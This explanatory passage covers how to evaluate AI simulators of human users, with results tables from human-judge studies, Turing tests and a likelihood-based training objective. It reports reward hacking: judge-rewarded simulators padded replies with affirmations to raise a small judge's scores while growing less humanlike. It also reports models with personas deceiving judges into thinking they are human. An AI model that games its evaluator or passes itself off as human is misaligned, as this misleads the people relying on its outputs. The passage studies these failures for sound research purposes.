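The researchers had 360 people choose which of two replies the real user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the simulated reply.

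| Simulator | Chats with an AI assistant | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real users | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Instead rewarded for seeming human | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the reward for seeming human raised the simulator's score from 41% to the ideal 50%. On chats, the fine-tuned simulator was already at 49%, and the same reward raised it to 57% (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%). Wang and colleagues present this as the best result, but it overshoots if the aim is to be indistinguishable, because a judge could learn to identify the human 57% of the time by picking the reply that seems less human.

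They also scored the simulators with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the same advantage on chats. A new judge can reveal tricks that work only on the old one, but it may miss an exaggeration that fits what most judges, including people, expect a human to sound like. The simulator's chat replies also scored higher than real users' for how closely they engaged with the conversation. In one published example, the real user changes the subject while every simulator stays on it, much like the speakers in Synthetic-Persona-Chat.

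Chatbots have also been judged human more often than people have in live conversation. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a three-party Turing test, run by the university's researchers, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a suitable persona, and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. Without the persona, they chose the machines much less often. Dolan's (2026) *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

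A pass rate of 73% is better than 50% as a measure of whether a machine can deceive people, but worse for a simulator, because it means that judges reacted consistently to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real participants. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that instructions of this kind test strategies for deception, and that success shows only that developers can tune AI to pass an easy form of the test. The researchers who ran the test didn't train the models on judges' verdicts, though, so the result shows that a high score can reflect a difference from people, but not that optimisation produced the score.

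Passing doesn't always involve an excess. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish version of the test in which judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With only 36 games, the true rate could be some way above or below one half, but the result is what an accurate imitation would produce.

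### Learning from what people said

Fine-tuning on human replies needs no judge at all. With P for the human distribution and Q for the model's, the average log-probability of a human reply, which this training raises, is

E_P[ln Q(x)] = −H(P) − D(P‖Q).

H(P) measures how varied people's replies are, and training can't change it. The score is therefore highest when the model's distribution matches the human one. A simulator can't improve this score by exaggerating human behaviour, as it can with a count of persona mentions or a judge's verdict. A model can still memorise its training examples, so developers need to compute the score on conversations the model has not seen.

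Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared the two approaches in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to continue everyday conversations. In some versions, a judge rewarded replies for having the same meaning as the real one and for including all its information. In others, the model learned to predict the real reply. They tested each approach with and without letting the model write out reasoning first. Two people then chose between real and simulated replies in 100 conversations.

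| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Simulated reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Predicting real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But the model became worse at predicting people, and nobody preferred any of its replies. The replies were long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations. Rewarding a model for including all the information in a reply gives it little reason to leave anything else out, which helps to explain the length. Reasoning helped the model pursue whichever objective it was trained on, so it made the judge-trained version worse and the other version better.

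The judge was as small as the model it was judging, which probably made it easy to fool. Wang and colleagues trained a far better simulator using a much larger judge. They also tried a reward based on the probability of real replies, which did worse than their judge. But they didn't fully test Gandhi and colleagues' method, because they left out the part of the objective that trains the model directly on the human reply.

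One advantage of predicting real replies over comparing populations is that it takes account of the situation. If people are brief when fixing code and chatty when planning a holiday, a simulator that did the reverse could still have the right overall share of brief and chatty users, so a comparison that pooled the two tasks would not reveal the error. Prediction would reveal it, because the simulator would assign low probabilities to the real replies in both tasks.

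But like the automatic metrics in ConvAI2, this score doesn't measure what happens once a simulator has to respond to its own earlier lines. A slight tendency to agree might barely affect the score for each reply but still build up over 20 turns. To detect this, a developer needs complete simulated conversations, a discriminator that wasn't used to train the simulator, and enough unused human conversations to train that discriminator.
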